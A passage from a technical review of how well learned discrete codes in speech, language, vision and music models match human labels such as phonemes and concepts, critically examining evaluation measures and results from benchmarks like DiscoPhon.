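|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity and inverse purity | Yes | No | No | Yes |
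| PNMI | Yes | No | No | No |
| NMI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| BCubed precision and recall | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Not every use requires a measure that passes all four tests. PNMI fails three, but two of those failures occur because it ignores splits, which doesn't matter if the goal is only to measure how well codes predict labels.

### Edit distance and large clusters

All the measures in that table require each input to have one true label, which isn't the case when a system has to find the words in continuous speech. If a system cuts "cats eat" into "cat" and "seat", neither "cats" nor "eat" is quite the right label for the second segment. Researchers therefore transcribe each segment into the phonemes it covers and compare the transcriptions within each cluster. The usual measure, normalised edit distance, is the average distance over all pairs of segments that share a cluster. "Cat"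 and "cats" differ by one phoneme in four, so their distance is 0.25.

Malan and colleagues show that large clusters dominate this average. A cluster of ten segments has 45 pairs and a cluster of four has six, so the larger one gets 7.5 times the weight for 2.5 times as many segments. The measure also doesn't account for whether a word is spread over several clusters. Researchers often report it with the bitrate, the average number of bits per second needed to store the cluster numbers, but the bitrate is calculated without the true words.

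Their main alternative first averages the distance d within each cluster, then weights each cluster by its number of segments n(k). As a similarity, where higher is better, it is

weighted edit similarity = 1 − (1/N) Σₖ n(k) · (average d over pairs in cluster k)

In the ten-digit example, with each digit treated as a one-symbol word, the ordinary edit similarity is 82.5%. The merged code A has 20% of the images but 35% of the pairs. The weighted similarity is 89.9%, close to the purity.

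The inverse version swaps the roles of words and clusters. It represents each occurrence of a true word as the sequence of clusters it overlaps, then compares the sequences for the same word. A word can cover several clusters without penalty if the sequence is the same each time. The inverse score for the ten digits is 95.2%.

Malan and colleagues also propose a faster pair of measures, phoneme accuracy and its inverse, which compare each segment only with the most common transcription in its cluster. For single digits, these reduce to purity and inverse purity.

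To test the bias, they built two artificial vocabularies from correctly segmented English words, each with about 8,372 clusters. In one, the five largest clusters were pure and the smaller ones were mixed. In the other, the large clusters were mixed and the smaller ones were much purer.

| Measure | Large clusters pure | Large clusters mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Edit similarity | 77% | 26% |
| Weighted edit similarity | 46% | 62% |
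| Inverse edit similarity | 68% | 19% |

The first vocabulary scores much higher on the ordinary measure, even though only five of its thousands of clusters are reliably pure. With weighting, the second vocabulary scores higher, and the gap between the inverse scores falls from 49 percentage points to 13. The harmonic mean of the weighted measure and its inverse is about the same for both vocabularies. Malan and colleagues count this in favour of the harmonic mean because they consider the two vocabularies roughly equal in quality. That is a judgement about how much common words should matter, and someone who mainly needs common words might prefer the first vocabulary.

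They also compared three real systems with between 500 and 20,000 clusters. A graph-based system with 3,000 clusters had the best combined weighted score. Edit distance and bitrate barely distinguished it from another system with 1,000 clusters, but the graph-based system's cluster sizes were much closer to the true word frequencies. The recordings have 8,372 distinct words, nearly three times that system's number of clusters, so a high combined score doesn't guarantee one cluster per word.

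Malan and colleagues write that when the weighted measure is combined with its inverse, their measures satisfy every property except the rag bag. But the weighted formula seems to satisfy the rag bag test above, because its total penalty rises by 2 if the stray joins the clean code and by 1 if it joins the jumbled one. The weighted measures take about 28 times as long to compute as phoneme accuracy and its inverse. Malan and colleagues leave open whether the weighted measures predict how useful a vocabulary is for other tasks.

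### Choosing a measure

| Question about the codebook | Suitable measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a code's most common label give the right answer? | Purity | Ignores splits and tends to rise with codebook size |
| How often does an input have its label's most common code? | Inverse purity | Ignores mergers |
| How far does a code narrow down the possible labels? | PNMI | Ignores splits and depends on timing in speech |
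| Do codes and labels group the inputs in the same way? | BCubed precision and recall, or NMI | A combined score doesn't separate mergers from splits |
| Does each code have its own label? | One-to-one accuracy, with the table of counts | Penalises useful splits as much as arbitrary ones |
| Did the encoder capture a distinction that the codes lose? | Linear probe before quantisation, compared with PNMI or purity | Depends on how researchers train the probe |
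| Can the codes distinguish words that differ in one sound? | ABX | Short segments put large codebooks at a disadvantage |
| Do differences between codes reflect only differences between labels? | RSA | A low score doesn't identify the cause |
| Would the mapped codes give a readable transcript? | Phone error rate | Very sensitive to flickering codes |
| Do clusters match words when the word boundaries are uncertain? | Weighted edit similarity and its inverse | Slow to compute |
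| Will the codes work well in a language model or recogniser? | A direct test on that task | Requires training another model |

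## Do codes learned from speech match phonemes?

Codes learned from speech are good predictors of phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another, but they don't match phonemes one to one. In *DiscoPhon*, the best network gets roughly four phonemes in five right when a phoneme can have several codes, but it adds many phonemes that nobody spoke. When each phoneme must have exactly one code, every network makes more errors than there are phonemes to transcribe.

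### Why researchers study speech so often

Every language has a small set of phonemes. The twelve languages in *DiscoPhon* have between 27 and 42 each. Researchers can therefore compare codes with a ready-made list of labels, whereas no comparable list exists of everything a photograph can contain.

Forced alignment can also label each moment of speech automatically. The software takes a recording and its transcript, looks up each word in a pronunciation dictionary, and estimates when each phoneme starts and ends in the audio. An hour of speech gives 180,000 labelled frames of 20 milliseconds. But the labels follow the dictionary, so if a speaker leaves out a sound, the alignment may still include it, and a code that correctly reflects its absence will count as wrong.

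There are also practical reasons to ask whether learned codes match phonemes. Dunbar, Hamilakis and Dupoux (2022) review the Zero Resource Speech Challenge, a series of competitions begun in 2015 to develop speech systems that learn from raw audio, without text or expert labels. One of its four tasks is to discover the units of sound. Half of the world's languages may disappear by the end of the century, many before anyone has documented them, and *DiscoPhon* suggests that software could help linguists list the phonemes of an unfamiliar language. Children show that such learning is possible. *SpidR-Adapt* (Luthra, Shen and colleagues, 2025) notes that infants pick up the basic units of a language from only a few hundred hours of speech.

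### From the first test to the WavLM matrices

van den Oord and colleagues ran the first test of this kind on a VQ-VAE in 2017. Their network had 128 codes and chose one for every 40 milliseconds of audio. After training, a majority mapping from these codes to 41 phonemes was right 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for always guessing the most common phoneme.

The codes therefore carried a lot of information about phonemes, but the dictionary would still have got about half the symbols wrong. Several codes could share a phoneme, although the paper calls the comparison "one-to-one". Chorowski and colleagues later reached 64.5% accuracy with far more codes and a stricter test.

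Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the codes left out the speaker's voice. Van den Oord and colleagues gave the decoder the speaker's identity, so the codes didn't have to represent the voice. When they encoded one person's sentence and decoded it with another person's identity, the words stayed the same and the voice changed.

Prediction worked better than reconstruction for learning such codes. *A Comparison of Discrete Latent Variable Models for Speech Representation Learning* (Zhou, Baevski and Auli, 2020) tested a VQ-VAE against vq-wav2vec, which learns codes by picking out the true continuation of a recording from a set of false ones. Both models used the same encoder design. On an ABX test, where guessing gives an error rate of 50%, vq-wav2vec had an error rate of 13.2% and the VQ-VAE 18.7%. A plausible reason is that a decoder needs pitch and other acoustic detail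 to rebuild a waveform, whereas the identity of the current sound is more useful for predicting the next one.

Zhou and colleagues also drew a heatmap of vq-wav2vec's codes against 39 phoneme classes. Many codes specialised in one class, but a large number corresponded to vowels and silence. Silence was a frequent label in those recordings, so this is consistent with how k-means tends to assign several codes to a common category and one code to several rare ones.

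Most recent work starts from a network trained to fill in hidden stretches of audio, then runs k-means on its internal vectors. Labrak and colleagues did this with WavLM, using 125 and 250 codes. In their matrices, codes specialise most strongly in silence, some vowels (as in "see" and "too") and consonants such as "s", "f" and "m". Similar vowels tend to share codes, and so do similar consonants. This pattern hardly changed when the researchers fitted k-means to other collections of recordings. V3, which learned in a completely different way, also confused similar sounds such as "s" and "z".

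Labrak and colleagues call their matrices quantitative evidence that codes capture phonemes, but give no accuracy or other score for the match. They also write that with 250 codes, each phoneme gets a more specific set of codes instead of fragmenting across unrelated regions. The heatmap alone can't show whether a phoneme's codes lie in related regions, because codes that are neighbours in the sorted picture can be far apart in the network. Measuring the distances between the codes' vectors would test this.

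### Twelve languages and two kinds of mapping

*DiscoPhon* is a stricter test because it measures how well codes match phonemes in unfamiliar languages. It has six languages for developing a method (German, Swahili, Tamil, Thai, Turkish and Ukrainian) and six for testing it (Basque, English, French, Japanese, Mandarin and Wolof). For each language, researchers get ten hours of unlabelled read speech, plus two hours with aligned phonemes for development and two for testing. A network's original training data may not include any of the twelve languages, which excludes most well-known speech networks because they were trained on English.

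The benchmark has two tracks. In the first, a system has 256 units (the benchmark's word for codes), and a majority mapping assigns each unit to the phoneme it most often occurs with. Two hours of speech contain about 360,000 frames, or 1,400 per unit, so chance inflates purity very little. In the second track, the system has as many units as the language has phonemes, plus one for silence, and an optimal one-to-one mapping pairs them. The main score in both tracks is the phone error rate, the number of errors in the resulting transcript per true phoneme.

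*DiscoPhon* tests two network designs, HuBERT and SpidR, each trained on two collections. One collection, VP-20, has 6,000 hours spread evenly over 20 languages. The other has 8,000 hours in 3,966 languages, half of them with less than ten minutes. Fine-tuning means continuing the same label-free training on the ten hours of the new language. These are the phone error rates, averaged over the six test languages:

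| Network and original training data | 256 units, before fine-tuning | 256 units, after | One-to-one, before fine-tuning | One-to-one, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, 3,966 languages | 126.46% | 113.55% | 264.84% | 192.01% |
| HuBERT, VP-20 | 127.02% | 98.02% | 196.58% | 178.67% |
| SpidR, 3,966 languages | 84.81% | 65.44% | 142.06% | 133.47% |
| SpidR, VP-20 | 64.48% | 61.67% | 120.03% | 136.62% |

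The fine-tuned SpidR VP-20 network has the lowest error in the first track, at 61.67%, but its error in the second is 136.62%. Fine-tuning on ten hours of the target language slightly lowered its error in the first track, where labels could be used to group the units into phonemes, but raised it in the second, which required finding the phoneme inventory without labels.

### How an error rate can exceed 100%

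Each true phoneme can count as only one substitution or deletion, so those errors can't total more than 100%, but insertions have no limit. An error rate of 136.62% therefore means at least 36.62 insertions for every 100 true phonemes. An empty transcript would score 100%, because every phoneme would count as a deletion. By this measure, all eight one-to-one results score worse than an empty transcript, although an empty transcript tells the reader less.

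Insertions are also the main problem in the first track. For the fine-tuned SpidR VP-20 network, *DiscoPhon* reports that 69% of all errors are insertions, 28% are substitutions and 4% are deletions. If these shares hold for the test languages, an error rate of 61.67% means about 43 insertions, 17 substitutions and 2 deletions per 100 phonemes. About 80 of the 100 phonemes would then be correct, many more than the error rate suggests, but they would be mixed in with 43 extra symbols. Many of the substitutions replace a consonant, even a "p" or an "s", with a simple vowel.

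The average also hides large differences between languages. The same network's error rate ranges from 41.34% in Basque to 95.98% in Mandarin. The other four test languages average about 58%, so Mandarin is the outlier. *DiscoPhon* doesn't explain the spread. Inventory size can't fully explain it, because Japanese has 42 phonemes in the benchmark, as many as Mandarin. The original training data may matter more. VP-20 consists of speeches in European languages, including Spanish, which has the same five simple vowels as Basque, but none similar to Mandarin.

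Results for two networks trained on English suggest that codes match phonemes much better in the training language than in others. *GSLM2* (2026) scored both networks on the same benchmark with a majority mapping, even though the benchmark bars training on its test languages, which include English. SpidR had a phone error rate of 35.6% on English but averaged 80.8% over all six test languages. For its successor, SpidR 2.0, the figures were 35.0% and 66.7%. If both figures for each network come from the same layer, the average error rate on the other five languages is about 90% for SpidR and 73% for SpidR 2.0.

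Even on English, the networks contain much more information about phonemes than their codes show. A recogniser trained with phoneme labels on SpidR's internal vectors had an error of 5.17% on another English test, and one trained on SpidR 2.0's vectors had an error of 4.34%. *GSLM2* points out that the tests use different recordings and scoring, which may explain part of the gap. But a drop from 35% to about 5% is hard to explain unless the codes lose information, flicker, or both.

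### Is the one-to-one rule to blame?

*DiscoPhon* attributes the high error rates in the second track to the strict mapping, and denies that the smaller number of units is responsible. However, both change between the tracks. For SpidR there is even a third change, because its units come from the network's own prediction layers in the first track and from k-means in the second. HuBERT's units come from k-means in both, which makes it the better case for testing the claim. These are the error rates for the fine-tuned HuBERT VP-20 network:

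| Number of units | Majority mapping | One-to-one mapping |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 98.02% | no figure |
| One per phoneme, plus silence | no figure | 178.67% |

HuBERT's error rises by 81 percentage points and SpidR's by 75, so the switch to k-means probably isn't the main reason for SpidR's rise. The other two explanations can't be ruled out because half the table is empty.

The boundary scores at least show what kind of error grew. The benchmark reports the R-value, which measures how well a system places the boundaries between phonemes:

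R = 1 − ½ [ √((1 − h)² + s²) + |h − 1 − s| / √2 ]

Here h is the share of true boundaries that the system finds, and s is the number of boundaries it predicts in excess of the true number, divided by the true number. Perfect boundaries have h = 1 and s = 0, so R = 1. In the first track, *DiscoPhon* also gives F₁, which equals 2h / (2 + s). Solving the two equations for the fine-tuned SpidR VP-20 network gives h ≈ 0.78 and s ≈ 0.42, or about 42 surplus boundaries per 100 true ones. This is close to the breakdown above, where insertions exceeded deletions by about 40.

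In the second track, SpidR's R-value falls from 53.27% to 3.74%. If the network still finds at least 78% of the true boundaries, it must produce a surplus of 102 to 113 boundaries per 100 true ones. That is 60 to 70 more than in the first track, which would account for most of the 75-point rise in the error rate. The same calculation for HuBERT gives a surplus of about 82 in the first track and 145 to 150 in the second. These figures are rough because they treat an average over six languages as one language, but they suggest that most of the gap consists of extra symbols.

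The one-to-one rule could easily produce extra symbols. Suppose an "a" lasts six frames and gets the codes p p q q p p. If both codes mostly occur with "a", a majority mapping turns all six frames into a single "a". Under a one-to-one mapping, q must map to another phoneme, such as "o", so the transcript becomes "a o a", with two insertions.

Fewer units could produce the same transcript, but a majority mapping, which uses labels to group units into phonemes, can be more precise when each unit covers a narrower range of sounds. With only 40 units, a unit q might cover the middle of some "a"s and a larger number of "o"s, so the mapping would label it "o". With 256 units, q might be split into two narrower units, and the labels could assign one to "a" and the other to "o".

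SpidR 2.0 gives some support to *DiscoPhon*'s claim. On English recordings, it uses about 130 of its 256 codes, compared with about 200 for SpidR. *GSLM2* trained both models on the same 19 languages and used a majority mapping. On the test languages, SpidR 2.0 had a lower PNMI than SpidR (51.6% against 58.1%) but a much lower phone error rate (65.4% against 88.6%), so using fewer codes doesn't necessarily mean a worse transcript. However, SpidR 2.0 is a different network that holds each code for longer, and 130 codes is still about three times the number of phonemes in any of these languages.

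The claim is therefore plausible but untested. Filling in the lower left cell of the table would take no new training, because the units already exist and only the mapping would change. An error rate near 98% would indicate that the one-to-one rule is the problem, while one near 179% would indicate that the number of units is.

### Merging codes for the same sound

*DiscoPhon* suggests starting with many units and grouping them until there are as many as the language has phonemes. *ZeroSyl* (Visser, Malan and colleagues, 2026), a study of syllables, shows how much a single merger of this kind can change the scores. It cut English recordings into syllable-like segments, averaged WavLM's vectors within each segment, and ran k-means with 10,000 clusters. Many of the clusters represented silence.

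The researchers found these clusters without labels by repeatedly joining the most similar cluster centres until two large groups remained. They had noticed that one group contained silences and the other speech, so they replaced the smaller group with a single code. This reduced the codebook from 10,000 codes to 9,116.

| Measure | Before the merger | After |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | 80.5% | 79.9% |
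| Inverse purity | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| Normalised mutual information with syllables (like PNMI) | 89.5% | 88.9% |
| Telling real words from invented ones | 67.0% | 68.0% |
| Telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones | 58.6% | 60.5% |

Inverse purity rose by 12 percentage points, while purity and mutual information barely changed. The merger also improved the scores of language models trained on the codes, shown in the last two rows. The extra silence codes evidently carried little useful information.

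We can learn little about syllables from this gain, though, because it came entirely from how ZeroSyl handled silence, which isn't a syllable. Before the merger, ZeroSyl had the highest purity of the systems compared and the lowest inverse purity. Afterwards it had the highest score on both. A gain of 12 points from one label means that silences must make up at least about 12% of the segments. If nearly all of them now share the merged code, they supply at least 12 of the 32 points, which leaves at most 20 for the other 88% of segments. On average, a real syllable's most common code then covers at most about 23% of its occurrences, so its occurrences are still spread over at least four codes.

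Silence was an easy case because its clusters formed a separate branch. Merging the codes for one phoneme would be harder if some of them were closer to the codes for another phoneme than to each other.

### Do codes track variants of phonemes?

The English "t", like the "p" in "pin" and "spin", varies with its position. In "butter", many Americans pronounce it as a quick tap of the tongue, and in "kitten" it may become a catch in the throat. *DiscoPhon* describes its 256 units as essentially such variants. If that were right, most of the splitting of phonemes in these codebooks would be orderly, and a linguist could name each code.

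*Leveraging Allophony in Self-Supervised Speech Models for Atypical Pronunciation Assessment* tested something close to this. The researchers took all the occurrences of one phoneme, divided their vectors into 32 clusters, and repeated this for every phoneme. They then calculated how much the cluster reveals about the neighbouring sounds:

I(cluster; neighbours) / H(neighbours)

This measure is PNMI computed for a phoneme's neighbours instead of the phoneme itself. The neighbours stood in for the phoneme's variant because the recordings had no variant labels. Clusters of vectors from WavLM and XLS-R, another speech network, carried more information about the neighbours than clusters of standard acoustic measurements did.

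The result shows that the variation within a phoneme is partly systematic, but it doesn't establish that codes are variants. With 32 clusters and many possible neighbours, even random clusters would score above zero when a phoneme has few occurrences. That inflates all the scores, though it probably doesn't change which vectors do best. More importantly, the researchers clustered each phoneme separately, so no cluster could contain two phonemes, whereas a code in an ordinary codebook can. Neighbouring sounds may also affect the vectors without changing the pronunciation, because the network's input includes them.

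The last possibility is a serious one. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) describes networks that represent a sound and its neighbours in perpendicular parts of the same vector. K-means doesn't distinguish between these parts, because the squared distance between two vectors is the sum of both:

d² = d²(sound) + d²(neighbours)

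Suppose two "t"s sound identical but have very different neighbours, so the parts of their vectors that encode the neighbours are 3 apart. A "t" and a "d" with the same neighbours might be only 2 apart. The squared distances are 9 and 4, so k-means is more likely to group the "t" with the "d" than with the other "t". The resulting codes would track neighbouring sounds. In a table of counts they would look like variants of a phoneme, but they would also merge different phonemes. The Mimi codes for "s" and "g" could be an example, since each sound's codes had essentially nothing in common between two sentences.

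A code that perfectly captures one variant of a phoneme can still be counted as an error. In much American speech, "latter" and "ladder" sound the same because "t" and "d" become the same tap between vowels. Suppose a code stands for exactly this tap, and 60 of its 100 occurrences come from words with a "t" and 40 from words with a "d". Its purity is 60%, and the confusion matrix shows a merged code, even though the code represents a single sound perfectly. A dictionary-based alignment can't show that the sound is the same, since it labels the tap "t" in one word and "d" in the other. *DiscoPhon* acknowledges that its labels reflect standard pronunciations and that finer annotations would help to show whether networks learn sounds or phonemes.

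### How many phonemes does a language have?

The second track needs an exact number of phonemes for each language, and linguists often disagree about that number. *DiscoPhon* attributes this to a long tail of variants and "quasi-phonemes", sounds that don't clearly count as phonemes of their own. The disagreement is usually about how to group sounds into phonemes. Two linguists can agree on every sound in a recording and still group the sounds differently because they have different priorities, such as a short list of phonemes or simple rules for how each phoneme sounds in context.

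The benchmark's phoneme lists depend heavily on such choices. The Japanese list has 42 phonemes, but 12 are long versions of other sounds, such as a long "a". A linguist who treated length as a separate feature, or a long sound as two short ones in a row, would count 30. The Wolof list includes four consonants that begin with a nasal sound, such as "mb", which another linguist might analyse as two phonemes each. The Mandarin list has eleven simple vowels, but some linguists recognise only five and treat the rest as variants.

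*DiscoPhon*'s labels leave out Mandarin's tones. If each of the 15 vowels and diphthongs on the list counted as a separate phoneme in each of four tones, the inventory would grow from 42 to 87. Osakuade and King found that k-means tends to lose tone, but a network that preserves it doesn't score higher for doing so. In the second track, any code the network uses for tone is unavailable for a phoneme.

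These choices directly affect the score, because the number of phonemes sets both the number of units and the pairs that the mapping has to find. Japanese distinguishes long vowels from short ones, but a 20-millisecond frame from the middle of a long "a" may sound exactly like one from a short "a". The one-to-one track still requires different units for them, and a network could tell them apart only by using the surrounding frames. A network that used the same unit for both vowels, and held it longer for the long one, would represent the difference but fail to match this inventory.

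## Do codebooks fitted to language, vision and music models match human labels?

Codebooks fitted to language, vision and music models often contain codes that people can name, but there is little evidence that these codes match human concepts one to one. No closed list covers everything that a word, a patch of an image or a bar of music can express, so researchers usually name a code after looking at its inputs. They report how pure the codes are on some coarser label, or how coherent people and language models find them, rather than accuracy. The only near-perfect matches come from an experiment that had a list of concepts and used it to arrange the training data.

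### From labels to names

In the tests on digits, the labels existed before anyone saw the codes, so a code could fail to match any of them. But someone who names a code after looking at its contents will find a name for almost any collection. Suppose a code's most frequent words are "Arsenal", "Chelsea" and "Everton". A reader could call it "football clubs", "English clubs" or "sports news". All three names fit, and nobody can choose between them by counting until someone specifies which other words each name should cover.

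### A codebook between two layers

A language model represents each word as a vector and revises that vector at every layer. Much of the content carries over from one layer to the next. Garg and colleagues therefore trained their codebook to predict a higher layer from a lower one, instead of reconstructing its own input. In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer model that classifies text, they start with a word's vector x at layer 8. The encoder mixes x with a transformed copy:

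z = (1 − α)x + α · LN(Wx + b)

The model learns W, b and α, and LN rescales the transformed copy. Since α can't exceed 0.5, the original vector keeps at least half the weight. During training, the quantiser finds the five of its 400 codes closest to z and draws one at random, favouring the closest. The random draw keeps more codes in use. A decoder then predicts the layer 12 vectors of all the words.

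The decoder also receives the unquantised vectors z, so it can get details of a word without the code. Garg and colleagues intended this to let the codes represent broader concepts. When they removed the decoder's access to z, the code vectors became more alike in eight of nine settings.

The language experiments applied the method to four models and three collections of text: film reviews labelled positive or negative, online comments labelled toxic or not, and news stories labelled with one of four topics. RoBERTa and a similar model, BERT, had already learned to predict these labels, so the labels had shaped their vectors before the codebook was fitted to them. The other two models, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, received only a prompt describing the task.

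The study's main measure is label purity. Each word gets the label of its sentence, and the study averages purity over the codes. The table gives the range of this average across the four models. The last two columns show the average purity a code would have if its words were drawn at random from equally common labels.

| Collection | Label purity | Reported baseline | Random code with 5 words | Random code with 50 words |
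|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.67–0.76 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Comments | 0.60–0.66 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| News | 0.35–0.47 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The reported baselines are right only for large codes, but the study includes codes with as few as five words. With two labels, one in sixteen random codes of that size is perfectly pure. Words from the same sentence share a label, which makes high purity by chance even more likely. The codes seem to carry some information about the labels, but the gap between 0.50 and 0.76 overstates how much.

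Comparing whole sentences gives better evidence. Among film reviews that shared some vocabulary, RoBERTa's codes overlapped 4.3 times as much between sentences with the same label as between sentences with different labels, but RoBERTa had already learned the labels. For LLaMA, which had the highest purity, the ratio was only 1.05.

Label purity is also a poor measure of whether a code stands for a concept. A code for actors' names would be coherent, but its purity would be near 0.50 because actors appear in both positive and negative reviews. A code could also have a purity of 1 while containing only unrelated words from negative reviews.

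### Is "entertainment" a split label or a finer concept?

RoBERTa's codebook gives the word "entertainment" different codes in different reviews. It gets code 137 in a negative review that says a film fails to serve "as comic entertainment", and code 73 in a positive review that praises "over-the-top entertainment". Of the words with code 137, 91% come from negative reviews, and of those with code 73, 97% come from positive ones.

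The two codes split a single label if the label is the word "entertainment", but both are right if the label is the sentiment of the review. The codes may also stand for finer concepts, such as entertainment that fails and entertainment that succeeds. Garg and colleagues favour something like this last reading, since they take the two codes as a sign that the codebook encodes concepts rather than the surface form of words.

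The other examples make the sentiment reading more likely. The word "simply" also gets different codes in "quite simply terrible" and "simply an eminently enjoyable entertainment", although it means the same in both. In the news stories, "Sydney" gets one code in a report on Olympic gymnasts and another in a report on a mining company, although it refers to the same city. These codes appear to reflect the class of the sentence (its sentiment or topic), which RoBERTa had learned to encode in the representations of its words.

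The examples are also deliberately extreme, since they come from the words whose codes differed most between labels. For 28% to 76% of content words, depending on the model and the collection, the most common code differed between labels. Some of these differences must be due to chance, because a word needed only ten occurrences to qualify. The study doesn't report what percentage would be expected by chance.

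The words assigned to code 137 could help show whether it represents the finer concept or just "negative". The finer concept would be a good description if the code held "comedy", "fun" and "amusement" from bad reviews, but "negative" would be enough if it held all kinds of words from bad reviews. Researchers could also change the rest of the sentence from praise to complaint in small steps and see whether the codes of all its words switch together.

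### Can people and language models read the codes?

Garg and colleagues tested whether people could interpret the codes, using 14 participants and 19 film reviews. For each review, they took the word that contributed most to RoBERTa's prediction, found its code, and drew a word cloud of the other words with that code. The participants saw only the cloud and guessed whether the model had predicted a positive or a negative review. About half of the model's predictions were wrong by design, so knowing how reviews usually sound wasn't enough to guess them.

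| Measure | Codebook | Hierarchical clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses that matched the model's prediction | 78.2% | 54.1% |
| Agreement between participants (1 is perfect) | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Average confidence out of 10 | 8.4 | 6.0 |

Guessing would match the model's prediction about half the time, so the clusters were nearly useless for this task, while the codes helped. One of the word clouds contained "fake", "parody", "imitation" and "ripped", which may explain why the model predicted a negative review even though the review had praised two actors' imitations.

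Because the participants mostly agreed with each other, the study is closer to a test of 19 sentences than of 266 separate judgements. On that count, the codebook leads by roughly 15 sentences to 10. High agreement combined with 78% accuracy also means that on about four sentences, most participants found the code readable but drew the same wrong conclusion from its cloud. Participants were asked only for the sentiment, so the study doesn't establish whether people would give a code the same name.

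The paper also used four language models as judges. Each judge saw a text, the predicted label and the contents of the code, and rated from 1 to 3 how well the contents supported the prediction. The instructions were lenient, allowing the top rating for a recognisable but imprecise theme. The codebook still averaged only 1.89, below the 2 that meant "fair", while the other three methods averaged between 1.68 and 1.82. The codebook had the higher average in 24 of 36 pairwise comparisons, which is the paper's headline figure of 66.7%. On news stories, the judges' rankings of the methods barely agreed, with a concordance of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

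### A codebook against ordinary clustering

K-means can also divide a language model's vectors into 400 groups, so a learned codebook needs some advantage over it. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on the same three collections and four types of model. The learned codebook works within the last layer alone, and its decoder receives only the codes. Training starts from codes that are as far apart as possible and restarts any code that stays unused. After training, each code's concept vector is the average of the encoded vectors assigned to it.

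They compared the codebook with k-means and with hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups. To test whether the model depended on a concept, they removed the concept's direction from the vector behind the model's prediction and measured how much the model's confidence changed. Three language models also ranked the methods by how well their concepts explained 600 predictions.

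| Measure | Codebook | K-means | Hierarchical clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak memory | 2.5 GB for 500,000 words | 17.5 GB for 500,000 words | 229 GB for 200,000 words |
| Running time | 9 minutes for 500,000 words | 7 minutes for 500,000 words | 3.5 hours for 100,000 words |
| Largest change in confidence | 7 of 12 settings | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Best average rank from the judges | 8 of 12 settings | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

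The codebook learns from small batches, so its memory use hardly grows with the data, whereas hierarchical clustering has to compare every pair of words and failed beyond 200,000 words. The codebook's advantage in quality, measured by how much removing a concept changes the model's confidence, is smaller. On BERT and RoBERTa, the codebook usually differs by less than 0.02 from the better of hierarchical clustering and k-means. The clearest gain is on LLaMA with online comments, where removing the codebook's concept changed confidence by 0.123, compared with 0.080 for hierarchical clustering and 0.050 for k-means.

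The codebook also did best on different models in the two kinds of evaluation. On LLaMA, its concepts had the largest effect on confidence in all three collections, but the judges preferred another method every time. On BERT, the judges always preferred the codebook, but its concepts had the largest effect in only one collection. The concepts that most affect a model's confidence are evidently not always the ones that look most sensible to a reader.

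The judges may also have known which method produced each explanation. Yu and colleagues shuffled the order of the three explanations, but their published prompt has a field for each method's name. If they used the real names, the judges could have favoured the method whose name sounded most sophisticated.

The researchers named some of the codes from word clouds of their 100 most frequent words. In Qwen, one code contained "Sheffield", "Ramirez" and "Jeter", which they called baseball players, and another contained "Everton", "Arsenal" and "Chelsea", which they called football. The news collection has the single label "Sports" for both, so the two codes count as a split of one concept, although most readers would consider them better concepts than "Sports". The researchers don't estimate how many of the 400 codes have an equally clear name.

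### Codes for parts of images

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for images. It freezes an existing image classifier, fits a codebook to the vectors the classifier computes for small regions of an image, and trains a second, simple classifier that adds up evidence from the codes. On photographs of 200 bird species, one version identified 87.6% correctly, compared with 88.4% for the original network.

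The bird photographs also have human annotations of body parts, so the researchers could check whether each code responds consistently to the same part. The average purity, which measures this consistency, was only 0.47. Several earlier methods scored about the same, but PIP-Net reached 0.93. PIP-Net had retrained its network and used a finer grid of regions, and its purity fell to 0.34 on the coarser grid. The codes were nearly sufficient for naming the species even though they didn't match the body parts that people distinguish.

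Some codes also respond to regions from several object classes. In an explanation of a daisy photograph, the nearest examples for a single code came from multiple classes. This counts as a merged code when codes are compared with class labels, but a code for petals or for a radial pattern should occur in more than one class. Janusz and colleagues regard such sharing as an advantage. They also found that their codes were more stable than those of most rivals when they altered an image, which is useful but doesn't show what the codes mean.

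### When the researchers know the concepts

*CTD* ("Composition through Decomposition"; Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026) used a closed list of concepts and obtained much cleaner matches. It trained two networks, a sender and a receiver, to play a game. The sender sees 20 images that share one concept, such as blue, averages their vectors and sends the code nearest to the average. The receiver gets the code and has to pick the image with that concept from a set that also contains 20 others. In a second step, the images share several concepts, such as blue and triangle, and the sender has to combine several codes from the same codebook.

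The researchers then pair codes with concepts using the Hungarian algorithm, so the score measures accuracy under a one-to-one matching. The next table shows the results for the second step, including those from a version that skipped the first step.

| Collection | Concepts | Match after both steps | Match without the first step | Images picked correctly after both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial lists of attributes | 50 | 100% | 26% | 100% |
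| Coloured shapes | 17 | 100% | 47% | 99% |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 10 | 95% | 54% | 81% |
| Everyday photographs | 80 | 64% | 58% | 65% |

On the coloured shapes, each of the 17 concepts had its own code in all 4,000 cases tested. Photographs were harder, partly because the images in the two steps looked very different.

Labels played a large part in this success. The researchers used them to select images that shared exactly one concept, and they set the codebook size to the number of concepts. When the sender received a single image instead of a group in the first step, the match on the artificial lists became almost random. The experiment shows that codebook entries can match human concepts one to one, but not that training would produce this match without labels.

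It also confirms that extra codes tend to split labels. With single digits and a rule that restarts idle codes, the match with the labels fell from 100% with ten codes to 84% with 15 and 67% with 20, though the receiver still picked almost every image correctly. Without the restart rule, one codebook used only ten of its 20 codes and the match was 100%.

Good performance in the game didn't require human concepts. Carmeli and colleagues also converted their lists of attributes into QR codes, where changing one attribute alters many parts of the pattern. The receiver picked the right image about 96% of the time, but only 17% of the sender's codes matched concepts. For two objects that differed only in being ceramic or leather, the sender used two sets of five codes with none in common.

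### Rhythm, texture and intervals in music

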